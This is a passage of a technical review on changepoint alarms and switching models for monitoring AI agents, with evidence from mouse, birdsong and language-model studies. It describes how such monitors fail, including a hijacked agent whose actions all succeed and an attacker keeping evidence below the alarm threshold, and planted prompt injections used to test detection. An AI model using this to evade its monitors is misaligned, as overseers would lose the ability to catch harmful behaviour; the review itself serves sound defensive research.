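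| Failure rate in the loop (Normal: 0.1) | Divergence per step | Delay at one false alarm per 1,000 steps | Delay at one per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.76 | 4 | 7 |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 9 | 15 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 156 | 259 |

Making false alarms a hundred times rarer adds only two-thirds to the delay. A change in the strength of the evidence affects the delay much more. An agent whose failure rate only doubles could finish most tasks before the alarm sounds. A designer who wants a faster alarm should therefore look first for better telemetry. Adding independent signals shortens the delay because their divergences add up.

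These delays are approximations that become accurate as false alarms become very rare. Veeravalli and Banerjee compared a refined version of the formula with simulations of a related Bayesian alarm. When about one alarm in eight was false, the formula gave a delay of 10.3 steps and the simulation gave 6.9. When fewer than one in 100,000 were false, the formula gave 30.2 steps and the simulation gave 27.6.

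For agents that fail within a few steps, the lack of evidence is a bigger problem than the approximation. Three steps can produce at most three failures, which add 5.38 to the statistic, so an alarm that must go off by the third step needs a threshold of 5.38 or lower. At 5.38, Lorden's bound guarantees an average of only 216 steps before a false alarm. The bound is cautious, and a direct calculation for this example puts the true average at roughly 760 steps, which means a false alarm in about 6% of healthy 50-step runs. But the alarm would catch a three-step failure only if all three actions failed, which happens in 0.6³, or 22%, of such cases. This is consistent with Dubey's result on AFTraj-2K, where the monitor caught none of the failures that ended within three steps of onset.

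When a late alarm is worthless, the useful measure is the probability of an alarm before the harm occurs, at a stated false-alarm rate, not the average delay. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) argues that average delay is the wrong measure for changes that last only a limited time, and focuses on detecting them reliably.

### Tracking the time since the last change

*Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) introduced a method that, unlike CUSUM, does not need a specific *f*₁. It computes a probability for every possible *run length*, the number of observations since the last change. At each step, the run length either grows by one or resets to zero, and the *hazard function* gives the probability of a reset. If changes come every 50 steps on average and are equally likely at any time, the hazard is always 1/50.

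For each possible run length, the method predicts the next observation using only the data since that run began. It then raises the probability of the run lengths that predicted well. *Active multi-fidelity Bayesian online changepoint detection* (2021) notes that this recursion is essentially the one for hidden Markov models, with the run length as the hidden state. The number of possible run lengths grows with the record, but dropping the very improbable ones keeps the average computation per step constant.

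Suppose the agent has failed twice in 20 steps, the hazard is 1/50, and the method treats every failure rate as equally likely at the start of a new run. If the agent then fails three times in a row, the probability that a change occurred during those three steps is 0.57. It rises to 0.81 after a fourth failure and 0.93 after a fifth. The forward filter, which is given both failure rates in advance, reaches 0.87 after the third failure. This method takes two more steps to pass that level because it isn't given the failure rate of a looping agent.

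The method has two drawbacks for monitoring. It treats each run as new, so it can't recognize a mode it has seen before. It also responds to changes for the better as readily as to changes for the worse, so the designer must add a rule for which changes deserve an alarm. Adams and MacKay assumed that observations within a run are independent. They demonstrated the method on oil-well measurements, stock returns from 1972 to 1975 and the dates of coal-mining disasters. The inferred changes in the well data matched visible jumps, but Adams and MacKay did not report a false-alarm rate or a detection delay.

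### Alarms that stay valid under continuous checking

If a monitor repeats a conventional statistical test after every step, its false alarms build up over the run. An *e-process* avoids this problem. Its value is like the money held by a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets against the hypothesis that the agent is healthy, at odds that would be fair or worse if the agent were healthy. Under that hypothesis, the gambler's expected money is at most one dollar, no matter when the betting stops.

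The alarm threshold comes from *Ville's inequality*, which says that if the hypothesis is true, the probability that an e-process *ever* reaches 1/*α* is at most *α* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024, *Hypothesis testing with e-values*). To keep the false-alarm rate per run at or below 5%, the monitor raises an alarm when the gambler has at least 20 dollars. In the example, each failure multiplies the money by 6 and each success by 4/9. The bet is fair for a healthy agent because 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 4/9 = 1.

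If the loop begins at the first step, two failures are enough to raise an alarm. But if the agent first works normally for 50 steps, with five failures among them, the gambler has almost no money left, and it would then take 18 failures in a row to raise the alarm. The e-process tests whether the whole run is healthy, so the 50 normal steps count as evidence that it is.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve this by starting a new e-process at every step and either taking the largest, as CUSUM does, or adding them up. Adding them up is equivalent to giving the gambler a new dollar at each step. If the gambler starts with nothing, four failures in a row bring the total to 6, 42, 258 and then 1,554 dollars, so with a threshold of 1,000 this alarm goes off at the fourth failure, the same point as CUSUM.

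An e-detector also gives a different guarantee from an e-process. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (2026) describes the difference as one of budget, because the expected value of an e-process is at most one, while that of an e-detector can be as large as the expected number of steps so far. An alarm set at a threshold of *γ* therefore comes after at least *γ* healthy steps on average, but a false alarm will eventually come. A designer who wants to limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm must accept a detection delay that typically grows with the logarithm of the onset time. The average of several e-detectors is also an e-detector, so a monitor could average one for loops, one for hijacking and one for stalling and keep the same guarantee.

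### E-valuator: a test on agents' scores

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) applies e-processes to language-model agents. It uses a *verifier*, a model that scores a run after each step by how likely the run is to succeed, to test the hypothesis that the run will end in a correct answer. The e-process is the probability density of the scores so far among failing runs, divided by their density among successful ones. When the run is going to fail, the logarithm of this ratio grows faster on average than that of any other e-process.

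Nobody knows these densities, so E-valuator estimates their ratio. For each step number, it fits a logistic regression that predicts failure from the scores up to that step, then divides the predicted odds of failure by the overall odds. If the regression gives a 75% chance of failure and half of all runs fail, the ratio is 3.

When the ratio is estimated, a threshold of 1/*α* no longer guarantees the false-alarm rate. E-valuator therefore sets its threshold using a second set of labelled runs. Like Dubey's monitor, it uses the highest value from each successful run, but it adds a margin because the number of runs is limited. With Sadhuka and colleagues' split of the error budget, a 5% false-alarm rate requires at least 116 successful runs. With fewer, the threshold is infinite and the alarm never goes off.

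The tests covered six sets of mathematics and question-answering problems, two tool-using agents and Claude Sonnet 4 reasoning step by step. E-valuator kept the false-alarm rate below the target on all six. A variant of the theoretical threshold exceeded the target on four, which shows that the estimation error matters in practice. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several searches, the results with a target of 40% were:

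| Method | False-alarm rate | Failing runs caught |
|---|---|---|
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |
| Variant of the theoretical threshold | 41% | 84% |
| Raw verifier scores | 60% | 84% |
| Raw scores with a calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |

On the MATH problems, with a target of 30%, E-valuator took an average of 5.5 steps to flag a failing run, while the other methods took at least 6.8. Stopping flagged runs on MATH reduced token use by 16% and the agent's accuracy by a similar proportion, 14%.

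These results come directly from agents and support using calibrated sequential alarms. They are only indirect evidence about regime shifts, because the method compares successful runs with failed ones and doesn't model when a shift begins. On MATH, many alarms came after the first action, when the agent had no earlier regime to leave. The false-alarm rates above are also much higher than most operators would accept. The verifiers were weak, with AUROCs between 0.59 and 0.70, and a better one should allow stricter false-alarm targets.

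### What breaks the guarantees

The CUSUM calculations above assume that steps are independent, but agents often retry the same action after it fails. Suppose a healthy agent still fails 10% of the time overall, but fails half the time right after a failure. Runs of four failures then begin about once every 160 steps, and each one sets off the alarm, which was supposed to run for an average of 1,000 steps before a false alarm.

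One remedy is to compare each observation with what the healthy model predicts given the steps before it. In this case, a second failure would add only log(0.6/0.5), or 0.18, instead of 1.79. Veeravalli and Banerjee describe a proof by Tze Leung Lai that this generalized CUSUM keeps its false-alarm guarantee and, under further conditions, has the best possible delay to a first approximation. This method needs a good model of how healthy steps depend on each other. E-valuator's other remedy is to calibrate on the highest value in each complete run, which allows any dependence within a run. New runs must still resemble the calibration runs, which Xie considers hard to justify once users adapt to earlier answers, tools feed results back and developers update the model.

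CUSUM can miss a change when the *post-change distribution is unknown*. The version designed for a failure rate of 0.6 gains evidence on average only if the new rate is above 0.31. At 0.2, the sum tends to fall back to zero, and the alarm goes off only by chance. Lorden's *generalized likelihood ratio* test searches over all possible failure rates as well as all onsets at each step. It has approximately the same delay as a CUSUM designed for the true rate, but it has no simple recursion and must keep past data. A solution that takes less computation is to design CUSUM for the smallest change worth detecting. A CUSUM designed for a rate of 0.3 would take about 12 steps instead of 9 to detect a loop with a rate of 0.6, and about 45 to detect one with a rate of 0.3. Neither solution helps if the new regime leaves the monitored quantity unchanged, as when a hijacked agent's commands all succeed,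 or if an attacker deliberately keeps the evidence below the threshold.

The most common problem is an *estimated baseline*. If the designer believes the healthy failure rate is 0.1 but it is actually 0.2, the guaranteed average run length falls from 1,000 steps to about 21. This mistake is easy to make because estimating a rate of 0.1 from 100 healthy steps is accurate only to within about ±0.06.

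Benchmarks on other kinds of data show the same weakness. *What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) tested detectors on simulated data streams, some of which never changed. DDM, a common detector that monitors a model's error rate, raised an alarm on 80% of the unchanging streams at its default settings, and no setting Oda tried eliminated its false alarms. Page–Hinkley, which is closely related to CUSUM, avoided false alarms only at a threshold that missed every change in one family of streams. Oda found a threshold at which WATCH, a more recent method, raised no false alarms on one set of unchanging streams, but it still raised alarms on two of five new unchanging streams. An e-process had no false alarms and took about 20% longer to detect changes than repeated conventional testing, which has no valid error rate. In a separate test on clear changes, valid monitoring took 1.8 to 2.6 times as long.

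### Combining a switching model with a changepoint alarm

Because healthy agents also change mode, a useful alarm would respond only when the pattern of switching changes. Guo and Su (2026) built such an alarm for self-driving cars in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*. It appears to be the closest anyone has come to combining the two families on an AI system. They monitored neural networks that predict where nearby vehicles will go. The prediction errors followed a two-state HMM. Both states are part of normal driving, with small errors in routine traffic and larger ones during complicated interactions.

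The alarm groups the errors into blocks of 50 rather than running a forward filter. Within each block, it uses pairs of consecutive errors, because pairs contain information about switching that single errors lack. It measures the distance between these pairs and those from normal driving, subtracts a constant for the usual variation, and adds the result to a CUSUM. Computing this distance requires no model of the new regime, so the method works when the post-change distribution is unknown.

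Guo and Su tested the detector on three sets of real traffic recordings after shifting the vehicles' paths by up to a meter. Its AUROC was 0.93 on highways and 0.84 in dense Beijing traffic, compared with 0.88 and 0.77 for the best alternative. It also shortened the delay by about 15% to 35% at similar false-alarm levels. When the post-change distribution was unknown, its delay was 16.7, about the same as the 16.4 of a CUSUM designed for that situation. A CUSUM with the wrong model took 25.8.

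The evidence for agents is indirect. The shifts were artificial and large, increasing the average prediction error by 148%. At the threshold that caught 95% of them, the false-positive rate was still 24% on highways and 39% in Beijing. The delays are also hard to translate into practice, because the study sets the mean time to false alarm at about 1 or 2 without making the unit clear. The block length would be another obstacle, because 50 steps can be an agent's entire run, whereas a car produces 50 prediction errors in five seconds. The first comparison could therefore come only after the agent had finished.

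## Studies of animals and people: what switching models found and where they mislead

Guo and Su could build their alarm because they already had a model of how normal driving switches between two modes. Nobody has such a model for most AI agents. Biologists who study animals also start without one, and can only infer an animal's modes from its behavior. They have had time to find out how these inferences go wrong and to develop checks.

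### Engaged and biased states

A trained mouse sometimes gives the wrong answer even when the right one is obvious. These errors, called lapses, can make up 10% to 20% of trials in experiments with rodents. The standard model assumes that the animal has a fixed chance of ignoring what it sees on each trial, independent of other trials. Ashwood and colleagues tested this model against the GLM-HMM described above, in which a strategy can persist from one trial to the next.

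The main data came from 37 mice that turned a wheel to show whether a striped pattern had appeared on the left or right of a screen. A three-state GLM-HMM predicted held-out choices better than the constant-lapse model for every mouse. On average, it was 2.8% more accurate than the constant-lapse model and 4.2% more accurate than a model with one fixed strategy, which predicted 78% of choices correctly. For one mouse, the gains were 7% and 12%.

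Ashwood and colleagues called the state in which the mouse mostly followed the image "engaged", and the two in which it favored the left or the right "biased". One mouse was correct on 80% of trials overall, but on 90% in the engaged state and 60% and 58% in the biased states. The median mouse was engaged on 69% of trials. The engaged state typically lasted 24 trials at a time, and the biased states 12 or 13. If lapses occurred independently on 20% of trials, the average run of lapses would last 1.25 trials.

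Ashwood and colleagues also showed that the two explanations can produce indistinguishable psychometric curves, which plot an animal's choices against the strength of the stimulus. Similarly, an agent's overall failure rate can't distinguish random failures on 20% of actions from 40 successful steps followed by ten failures in a row.

The gains in accuracy are modest because a single strategy already predicts most choices of a mouse that is usually engaged. A real change of state can also be hard to detect in time. Suppose a CUSUM monitored the example mouse and recorded only whether each choice was correct. When the error rate rises from 10% to about 41%, each trial adds an average of 0.33 nats of evidence, so a CUSUM set to allow one false alarm per 1,000 trials would take about 21 trials to detect the change. Most visits to a biased state would be over by then. Recording the side of each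 choice would shorten the delay, because a left-biased mouse makes most of its errors when the image is on the right.

Hulsey, Zumwalt and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-making dynamics are predicted by arousal and uninstructed movements*, found larger gains in 13 mice that licked left or right to classify sounds or images. The model treated doing nothing as a third choice. For one mouse, a four-state model predicted 78% of choices, compared with 70% for a one-state model. Across all 13 mice, the best models predicted 75.7% of choices, an improvement of 10.8%. For these figures, Hulsey and colleagues inferred the state on each test trial from the trials before it, as a live monitor must.

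Some changes were abrupt. In one session, a mouse licked mostly to the left for 30 trials, stopped responding for 14, went back to licking left for 29, and then responded accurately for about 20 minutes.

The evidence from people is weaker. Ashwood and colleagues fitted their model to data from 27 people who judged which of two clouds of dots moved more coherently. For 24 of them, a model with two or three states outperformed the constant-lapse model, and the median session contained six changes of state. But the two-state model improved the prediction by only 0.013 bits per trial, compared with 0.09 for the three-state model of the example mouse. The people also stayed fairly engaged in both states, and the main difference between the states was the answer people favored. The result is therefore stronger evidence for shifts in bias than for lapses of attention.

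A biased state, like repetition by an agent, isn't always a fault. In the wheel-task trials that Ashwood and colleagues analyzed, the image was equally likely to appear on either side, so any bias reduced the mouse's rewards. Mohammadi and colleagues studied mice during blocks of trials in which the image was more likely to appear on one side. Their mice used each biased strategy mostly in blocks that favored the same side, and performed well.

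Normal behavior can also depend on how long a session has lasted. In a second task, mice judged how fast a light was flashing. They usually started in a biased state and were unlikely to become engaged in the first 50 trials. A monitor calibrated on the middle of these sessions would have raised false alarms at the start of most of them.

### Dividing movement into syllables

Researchers also use switching models to study animals that have no task. *MoSeq* (Motion Sequencing) fits an autoregressive HMM to depth videos of mice and divides their movement into "syllables", brief recurring movements such as rears, turns and pauses. *Keypoint-MoSeq* (Weinreb, Pearl and colleagues, 2024) adapts this method to ordinary video, where a neural network tracks body points such as the ears and spine.

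When Weinreb and colleagues applied the original model to the tracked points, it produced implausibly short syllables. The estimated position of a body part jittered even when the mouse was still, and the model treated the jitter as changes in behavior. To confirm that the jitter was tracking error, they filmed the same body part with several cameras. The overall movements matched across cameras, but the jitter did not. Smoothing the data removed the jitter but also blurred the real transitions. They solved the problem with a switching linear dynamical system, whose extra hidden layer can attribute a sudden jump of one point to measurement error.

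Keypoint-MoSeq's syllables had a median length of about 400 milliseconds, while three other methods divided the same recordings into pieces of 33 to 100 milliseconds. When a mouse reared, keypoint-MoSeq typically registered one transition into the movement and one out of it, while B-SOiD, one of the other methods, registered five to ten transitions. An agent's telemetry also contains noise, such as delays from a slow server or reworded error messages, which a model could misclassify as a change of mode.

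The 400-millisecond syllable length is partly a choice, because MoSeq has a "stickiness" setting that controls how often syllables change, and users set it to match the timescale of the sudden changes they can see in mouse movement. The positions of the boundaries are better evidence, because researchers can compare them with other measurements.

### Evidence from outside the model

Because a switching model can find states that don't exist, biologists check its states against measurements that it did not use.

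Weinreb and colleagues put motion sensors on the heads of mice. The acceleration and angle of the head changed suddenly at keypoint-MoSeq's boundaries, but less so, or not at all, at the other methods' boundaries. Dopamine levels in a brain region that helps to select actions also changed more sharply at keypoint-MoSeq's boundaries, and its categories agreed better with labels assigned by human observers. However, all four methods captured coarse features of the movement equally well. A method that puts the boundaries in the wrong places can still summarize fairly well what an animal did, but it would be poor at signaling when the behavior changes.

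Ashwood and colleagues found that response times had different distributions in the engaged and biased decision-making states for all 37 mice, with the most extreme times in the biased states. The flashing-light task gave weaker support. Mice in that task failed to respond in time on 21% of trials, and these failures were only 3.2% more common outside the engaged state.

Hulsey and colleagues found stronger evidence by recording pupil size, facial movement and running speed just before each stimulus. A classifier using these measurements and their recent variability could distinguish the best-performing state from complete disengagement with 88.2% accuracy, and from the other poor states with 77.7% accuracy. The mice were most likely to perform well when their pupil size was moderate and varied little. Earlier work cited by Mohammadi and colleagues also showed that mice rely on different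 neural circuits in different states.

These results are good evidence that the states reflect something real in the animal, but they don't show that the states are discrete. Pupil size is continuous, and the probability of the best-performing state rose and fell gradually with it.

### Recognizing modes in real time

In *Spontaneous behaviour is structured by reinforcement without explicit reward*, Markowitz, Gillis and colleagues (2023) ran MoSeq in real time so that they could intervene during a chosen syllable. A depth camera recorded each mouse at 30 frames per second, and a forward filter updated the probability of every syllable after each frame. When the probability of the chosen syllable stayed above a threshold for three frames in a row, the system switched on a light that made neurons in the mouse's brain release dopamine. For recordings without this intervention, they used the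 same fitted model with Viterbi decoding.

The three-frame rule prevented false triggers but delayed the light by at least 67 milliseconds after the first frame above the threshold. The light then stayed on for 250 milliseconds. The median syllable lasted about 400 milliseconds, which left little time to spare, but the light nearly always went off before the next syllable began.

The mice began to use the chosen syllable more often and continued to do so in later sessions without the light. They did not increase their use of similar movements or of the syllables that came just before or after. If the live system had often mistaken one syllable for another, the mice would probably have learned the wrong ones. The result is also stronger evidence than a correlation with dopamine that syllables are real units of behavior. But only some of the mice learned, and reinforcement can work even if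 the system misses many instances of the syllable, so the experiment is better evidence of few false triggers than of a high detection rate.

In *Real-Time Segmentation and Classification of Birdsong Syllables for Learning Experiments*, Riekers, Göbl and colleagues (2026) measured delay and accuracy directly. Their system, Moove, recognizes the syllables of a Bengalese finch's song as the bird sings. It uses neural networks trained on labelled songs from the same bird, not a switching model. One network checks each 1.45-millisecond piece of sound, and the system registers an onset when three of five consecutive pieces appear to belong to a syllable. A second network then identifies the syllable from its first 30 milliseconds.

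The average delay from the detected onset to the system's response was 39 milliseconds, and 30 of these were spent collecting sound. Riekers and colleagues tested how accuracy depended on this wait:

| Sound collected after onset | Mean accuracy across five birds |
|---|---|
| 5.8 ms | 66.6% |
| 10.2 ms | 82.5% |
| 20.3 ms | 92.8% |
| 30.5 ms | 96.0% |
| 49.3 ms | 97.1% |

Most errors were between syllables that begin alike. In the bird the researchers examined most closely, complete recordings of these syllables were easy to tell apart, but their first 30 milliseconds overlapped. Similarly, a count of failed edits could not distinguish the Django run from the utils.py run after two failures.

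Moove's onsets agreed well with the offline labels for four of the five birds. F1 scores combine missed and false detections and have a maximum of 1. With an allowed error of 10 milliseconds, the scores for these four birds were between 0.95 and 0.99. The score for the fifth bird was only 0.82, because the standard settings discarded many true onsets, but retraining raised it to 0.92. In a live test on one bird, the system had to respond at a particular position in a series of repeated syllables. It did so in 34 of 36 cases, with one false positive.

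This performance required 113 to 573 hand-corrected stretches of song from each bird. Each stretch contains many syllables, so the researchers had thousands of labelled examples. Someone monitoring an agent for a rare failure will usually have far fewer. The fifth bird also shows that settings that suit four individuals may not suit another.

### Sudden and gradual change

A switching model represents gradual change as a series of steps, so finding states with one is not evidence that behavior changes suddenly. Ashwood and colleagues therefore compared their GLM-HMM with PsyTrack, a model in which the animal's strategy drifts a little on every trial. The GLM-HMM predicted held-out choices better for all 37 mice.

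They also used simulated data to check whether this comparison could distinguish the two possibilities. The GLM-HMM did better when the simulated behavior switched suddenly, and the two models did about equally well when it drifted gradually. The GLM-HMM did clearly better on the real data, which therefore favors discrete states, at least for trained mice in the 90 trials the study used from each session.

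Not every transition is sharp, however. Hulsey and colleagues assigned a trial to a state only if that state's probability was at least 0.8, and 13.1% of trials had no state that met this threshold. The mice typically spent 3.4 trials between two clear states. A monitor that must report exactly one mode at each step would hide this uncertainty.

Mice that are still learning change their behavior both suddenly and gradually. In *Infinite hidden Markov models can dissect the complexities of learning*, Bruijns, Lau and colleagues (2025) followed 134 mice through training on the wheel task, with an average of about 14,800 trials each. Their model adds a new state when behavior changes suddenly and lets the regression weights within each state drift between sessions.

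One mouse went through eight states. In the third, it began with a strong bias and improved over several sessions. The sixth, in which it performed well on both sides, appeared abruptly. In one of the later sessions, the mouse suddenly became strongly biased for about 50 trials and then recovered. Bruijns and colleagues point out that a GLM-HMM with fixed weights would tend to split a gradual improvement like the one in the third state into several states.

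The line between drift and a new state still depends partly on what the researchers choose. Bruijns and colleagues had trouble estimating how fast the weights drift, so they set the rate themselves. With a higher rate, the model could fit some of the apparent new states as drift.

An agent's weights normally stay fixed during a run, so this kind of slow learning is less of a concern. But the text in its context window grows with every step, which could change its behavior gradually. A designer should therefore compare a switching model with one in which behavior drifts gradually before treating the agent's states as discrete.

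### Models that find too many states

A model that leaves out something that affects behavior can need extra states to fit the data. Li and Bolker (2017), in *Incorporating periodic variability in hidden Markov models for animal movement*, demonstrated this with simulated animals that had two movement states. In some simulations, the chance of switching between the states depended on the time of day, and in some, the recorded positions contained GPS errors. They fitted HMMs with and without a daily cycle to 100 simulated records of each kind. They chose the number of states with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalizes extra parameters.

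| Simulated data (two true states) | States chosen by an HMM without a daily cycle | States chosen by an HMM with a daily cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Daily cycle, no GPS error | Two in under half of simulations; often more, up to five | Two in all 100 |
| Daily cycle and GPS error | Three and four about equally often | Three in nearly all |
| GPS error, no daily cycle | Three in about 75% | Three in about 75% |

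The third row shows that measurement error alone can create a state, even when the model of the animal's behavior is otherwise correct.

The same thing seems to happen with real animals. Li and Bolker analyzed four Florida panthers, each with roughly 10,000 to 15,000 hourly positions. Models without a daily cycle generally needed six, seven or more states. Adding a daily cycle reduced this to four or five, which was still more than the researchers could easily interpret. More data doesn't help, because the penalty for extra states then becomes small compared with the improvement in fit. Li and Bolker doubt that estimating the number of states is a sensible aim, since with enough data one could probably divide an animal's behavior into any number of modes.

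Li and Bolker's study also shows how a plot of decoded states can mislead. The panthers moved farther at some times of day than at others. The states decoded from the observed records with a three-state model reproduced this rhythm even though the model had no daily cycle, but the rhythm disappeared in new movements simulated from models without one. The decoded states followed the rhythm only because the decoding used the observed movements. For an agent, the obvious counterpart to time of day is the phase of the task. A model that omits the phase may need several states to describe one way of working, and its decoded states may still look convincing on finished runs.

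Rapid switching is a related problem. In *A sticky Poisson Hidden Markov Model for solving the problem of over-segmentation*, Li and La Camera (2025) studied recordings of neurons in the taste area of a rat's brain. An ordinary HMM with eight states switched between states faster than the neurons' firing rates could plausibly have changed. The likelihood on held-out data didn't help them choose a smaller model, because it kept rising or leveled off as they added states.

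They solved this by requiring each state to have at least a 0.8 probability of continuing from one 50-millisecond interval to the next, or an average duration of at least 250 milliseconds. The best model then had three states and no rapid switching. In tests on simulated data with known states, this sticky model with BIC generally recovered the correct number of states when the data contained 20 neurons. With 10 neurons, it tended to find too few states when the true number was 20 or more.

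The requirement works because neuroscientists know roughly how long such states last. Li and La Camera give 300 to 1,000 milliseconds as a reasonable range for their data. Nobody has a comparable estimate for agents. If each step of a run were one interval, a minimum of 0.8 would require every mode to last at least five steps on average, which would rule out a harmful mode that typically lasts three.

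Both groups that worked on sticky models also tested them on data without the structure they were looking for. When Weinreb and colleagues gave keypoint-MoSeq artificial data with no separate blocks of behavior, it correctly identified no distinct syllables. Li and La Camera shifted each simulated neuron's record by a different random amount, which destroyed the coordinated changes between states. Their model still returned states, although it estimated their number poorly. The fitting failed on every dataset only when they shuffled the time intervals.

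### Which checks carry over to agents

The same comparisons with simpler models apply directly to agents. Someone who fits a switching model to an agent can test whether it predicts new runs better than a one-regime model with the same inputs, and better than a model with gradual drift. They can also use simulated runs to check whether these comparisons would detect the difference, and shuffled runs to check whether the model finds modes where there are none.

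A slow response from a mouse can be a sign of disengagement, but a slow response from an agent may only mean that the server is busy or the answer is long. Better candidates for an independent measurement are labels from people who haven't seen the switching model's output and the results of tests that the model did not use as input.

Researchers can also restart an agent many times from the same point, which is impossible with a mouse. For example, they can save a run at step 30 and continue it 20 times. If a switching model gives a high probability of looping at that step, the continuations show how often the agent stays stuck.

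Operators can also test interventions on agents better than biologists can on animals, because an agent's run can be copied. The live MoSeq system switched on the light for only 75% of detections, so that Markowitz and colleagues could compare what happened with and without it. After an alarm, an agent's operator can interrupt one copy of the run and let another continue from the same step.

The greatest advantage of studying agents is that researchers can plant a change. If they insert an attacker's instruction at step 30, they know the earliest step at which a hijacking could begin. When the agent follows the instruction at once, they can measure the detection delay without asking anyone to label the onset, and they can measure the false-alarm rate on matching runs without the instruction. No one knows the true onset of a mouse's change of strategy, so biologists rely heavily on pupils,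 dopamine and human observers. Planted changes allow a more direct test, which an alarm for agents should have to pass.

These experiments also have limits. Continuing a run from a saved step is a fair test only if the files, websites and accounts that the agent uses also return to their earlier condition. A planted change may be easier to detect than a natural one. Ashwood and colleagues found similar states in most of their 37 mice, which is evidence about mice in general, but 37 runs of one model are more like 37 sessions with the same mouse. To show that a mode is common to agents, researchers would have to find it in different models and check for it again after each update.

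## Evidence that language models and agents have distinct modes

Two research groups have used switching linear dynamical systems, like those described above, to look for modes in several language models. The models answered questions by reasoning in text and used no tools, so they were not agents. The data were *activations*, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads and writes, which a monitor can record only with access to the model itself. Other researchers have studied behavior over long tasks, which is closer to what a monitor would record, but they did not fit switching models to it.

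### Regimes in written reasoning

Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, collected about 9,800 answers from eight models. They recorded the activations in the model's final layer at the end of each sentence and reduced them to 40 numbers, which kept about half of the variation. A single linear rule for predicting each sentence's activations from those of the previous sentence explained 51% of the variance. Its errors fell into clusters, which suggested that different sentences followed different rules. A switching model with four regimes explained 68% of the variance on new answers. In a separate comparison where both models used the same 40 numbers, a four-regime model explained 74% and a single-regime model 58%.

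These gains show that one rule doesn't fit every sentence, but they are weak evidence of lasting modes. The answers averaged only about four transitions between sentences, so there was little chance to observe a regime persisting. Carson and Reisizadeh suggest that the regimes could correspond to breaking down a problem, putting together an answer, exploring, or getting stuck in a failure loop, and that some could be "misaligned". They don't report checking these labels against the text of the answers.

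The fitted rules also transferred poorly to other language models. A switching model fitted to Llama-2-70B's answers to math problems explained 73% of the variance in that kind of data, 65% in Llama-2-70B's output on a different task, and only 48% in Mistral-7B's answers to the same math problems.

A test with planted misinformation is more relevant to monitoring. Carson and Reisizadeh had two language models reason for about 50 sentences on subjects such as vaccination, and inserted misleading prompts at set steps in some runs. At each step, they measured how strongly the model endorsed the false claim. Most runs either kept rejecting it or moved sharply to accepting it, and some resisted at first and then changed abruptly. A three-regime model predicted the final outcome with 88% accuracy for one language model and 85% for the other. Simpler methods did worse, although the researchers give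 those methods' accuracy as 52% to 68% in one place and 62% to 78% in another. They don't report how soon the three-regime model detected a change, or how often it would have raised a false alarm on runs without misleading prompts.

### What training for reasoning changes

*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* compared four base models with versions trained to reason step by step, using three sets of math problems and one of broader knowledge questions. The researchers split each finished answer into sentences and recorded the activations at the last token of each one. They compressed these activations with an encoder trained to place neighboring sentences close together. They then fitted a switching linear model with EM, chose the number of states with BIC, and used forward-backward smoothing to assign each sentence to its most probable state.

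The table gives averages across the four benchmarks. The effective number of states is lower than the actual number if the model spends most of its time in a few of them. Persistence is the share of sentences that are in the same state as the previous sentence.

| Base model | Effective states, base | Effective states, reasoning | Persistence, base | Persistence, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
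| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 2.60 | 5.30 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.60 | 4.65 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.00 | 5.80 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5.25 | 5.59 | 0.74 | 0.79 |

A persistence of 0.8 means that a state lasts about five sentences on average. Training for reasoning clearly raised the number of states in two models and persistence in two others. The researchers put more weight on a third measure, how far the transitions are from choosing the next state uniformly at random, which rose in all four models. But this measure adds little to the first two. If staying in the same state is the only transition more likely than chance, the measure equals the persistence minus 1/K, where K is the number of states, and that formula reproduces all eight reported averages to within 0.02.

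The researchers repeated the analysis on problems that both versions of a model had solved, to check whether the reasoning models were more persistent simply because they gave more correct answers. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average visit to a state still lasted 8.7 sentences in the reasoning version, compared with 2.9 in the other. The researchers also retrained the encoder on random pairs of sentences from the same answer, in case it had created the persistence by pulling neighboring sentences together. The reasoning models were still more persistent in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark.

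They also shuffled the sentences within each answer before fitting the switching model. For the reasoning version of the 14-billion-parameter model on one math benchmark, the average visit to a state fell from 8.0 sentences to 3.0. The switching model explained 0.06 more of the variance than a single linear rule before shuffling, and 0.35 less after. The states therefore depend on the order of the sentences. But the switching model still found states in shuffled text, as Li and La Camera's did in shifted neural recordings, so a plot of states is not by itself evidence of distinct modes. The gain on unshuffled answers was small, between 0.04 and 0.12 in the six comparisons with full figures. In all six, it was larger for the base model than for the reasoning model.

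In the *state-swap test*, the researchers applied the rule fitted for each state to a different state. Predictions became substantially worse for every model and benchmark, which shows that the rules differ but not that the language models switch suddenly between them. If behavior changed gradually, a switching model could divide the change into pieces and fit a different rule to each, and swapping those rules would also worsen predictions. Ashwood and colleagues addressed this problem in mice by comparing their switching model with one in which behavior drifts. The language-model study compares its switching model only with a single fixed rule.

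The researchers also prove that extra states in a fitted model can make behavior look less stable than it is. Suppose a real state covers 40% of sentences and continues with probability 0.8. If the fitted model contains two identical copies of that state and picks between them at random, the measured persistence falls by 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.16, but the fit does not change.

### Reasoning stages and failing answers

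The states mostly correspond to stages of reasoning. A separate language model labelled each sentence by its function, and the researchers compared these labels with the states. In the smallest model, one state contained 78% of the sentences that expressed uncertainty and 68% of those that checked earlier work. Giving the final answer had its own state in all three models they examined, while planning and setting up the problem were spread across several states. These results are not evidence of a mode for misconduct, and a change from calculating to checking is usually a good sign.

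The researchers' method, PrefixGuard, uses the states during a run. It estimates from past answers which states are more common in failures. It starts four attempts at a problem, stops each after a quarter of the token budget and scores them, partly by the share of sentences in failure-prone states. It then finishes the best attempt, makes some new ones and picks an answer by a fixed rule. PrefixGuard was more accurate than self-consistency, which takes the most common of several answers, in 11 of the 12 combinations. The average gain across all 12 was 4.5 percentage points. The largest gain, from 87.5% to 100%, came from a set of only 21 problems.

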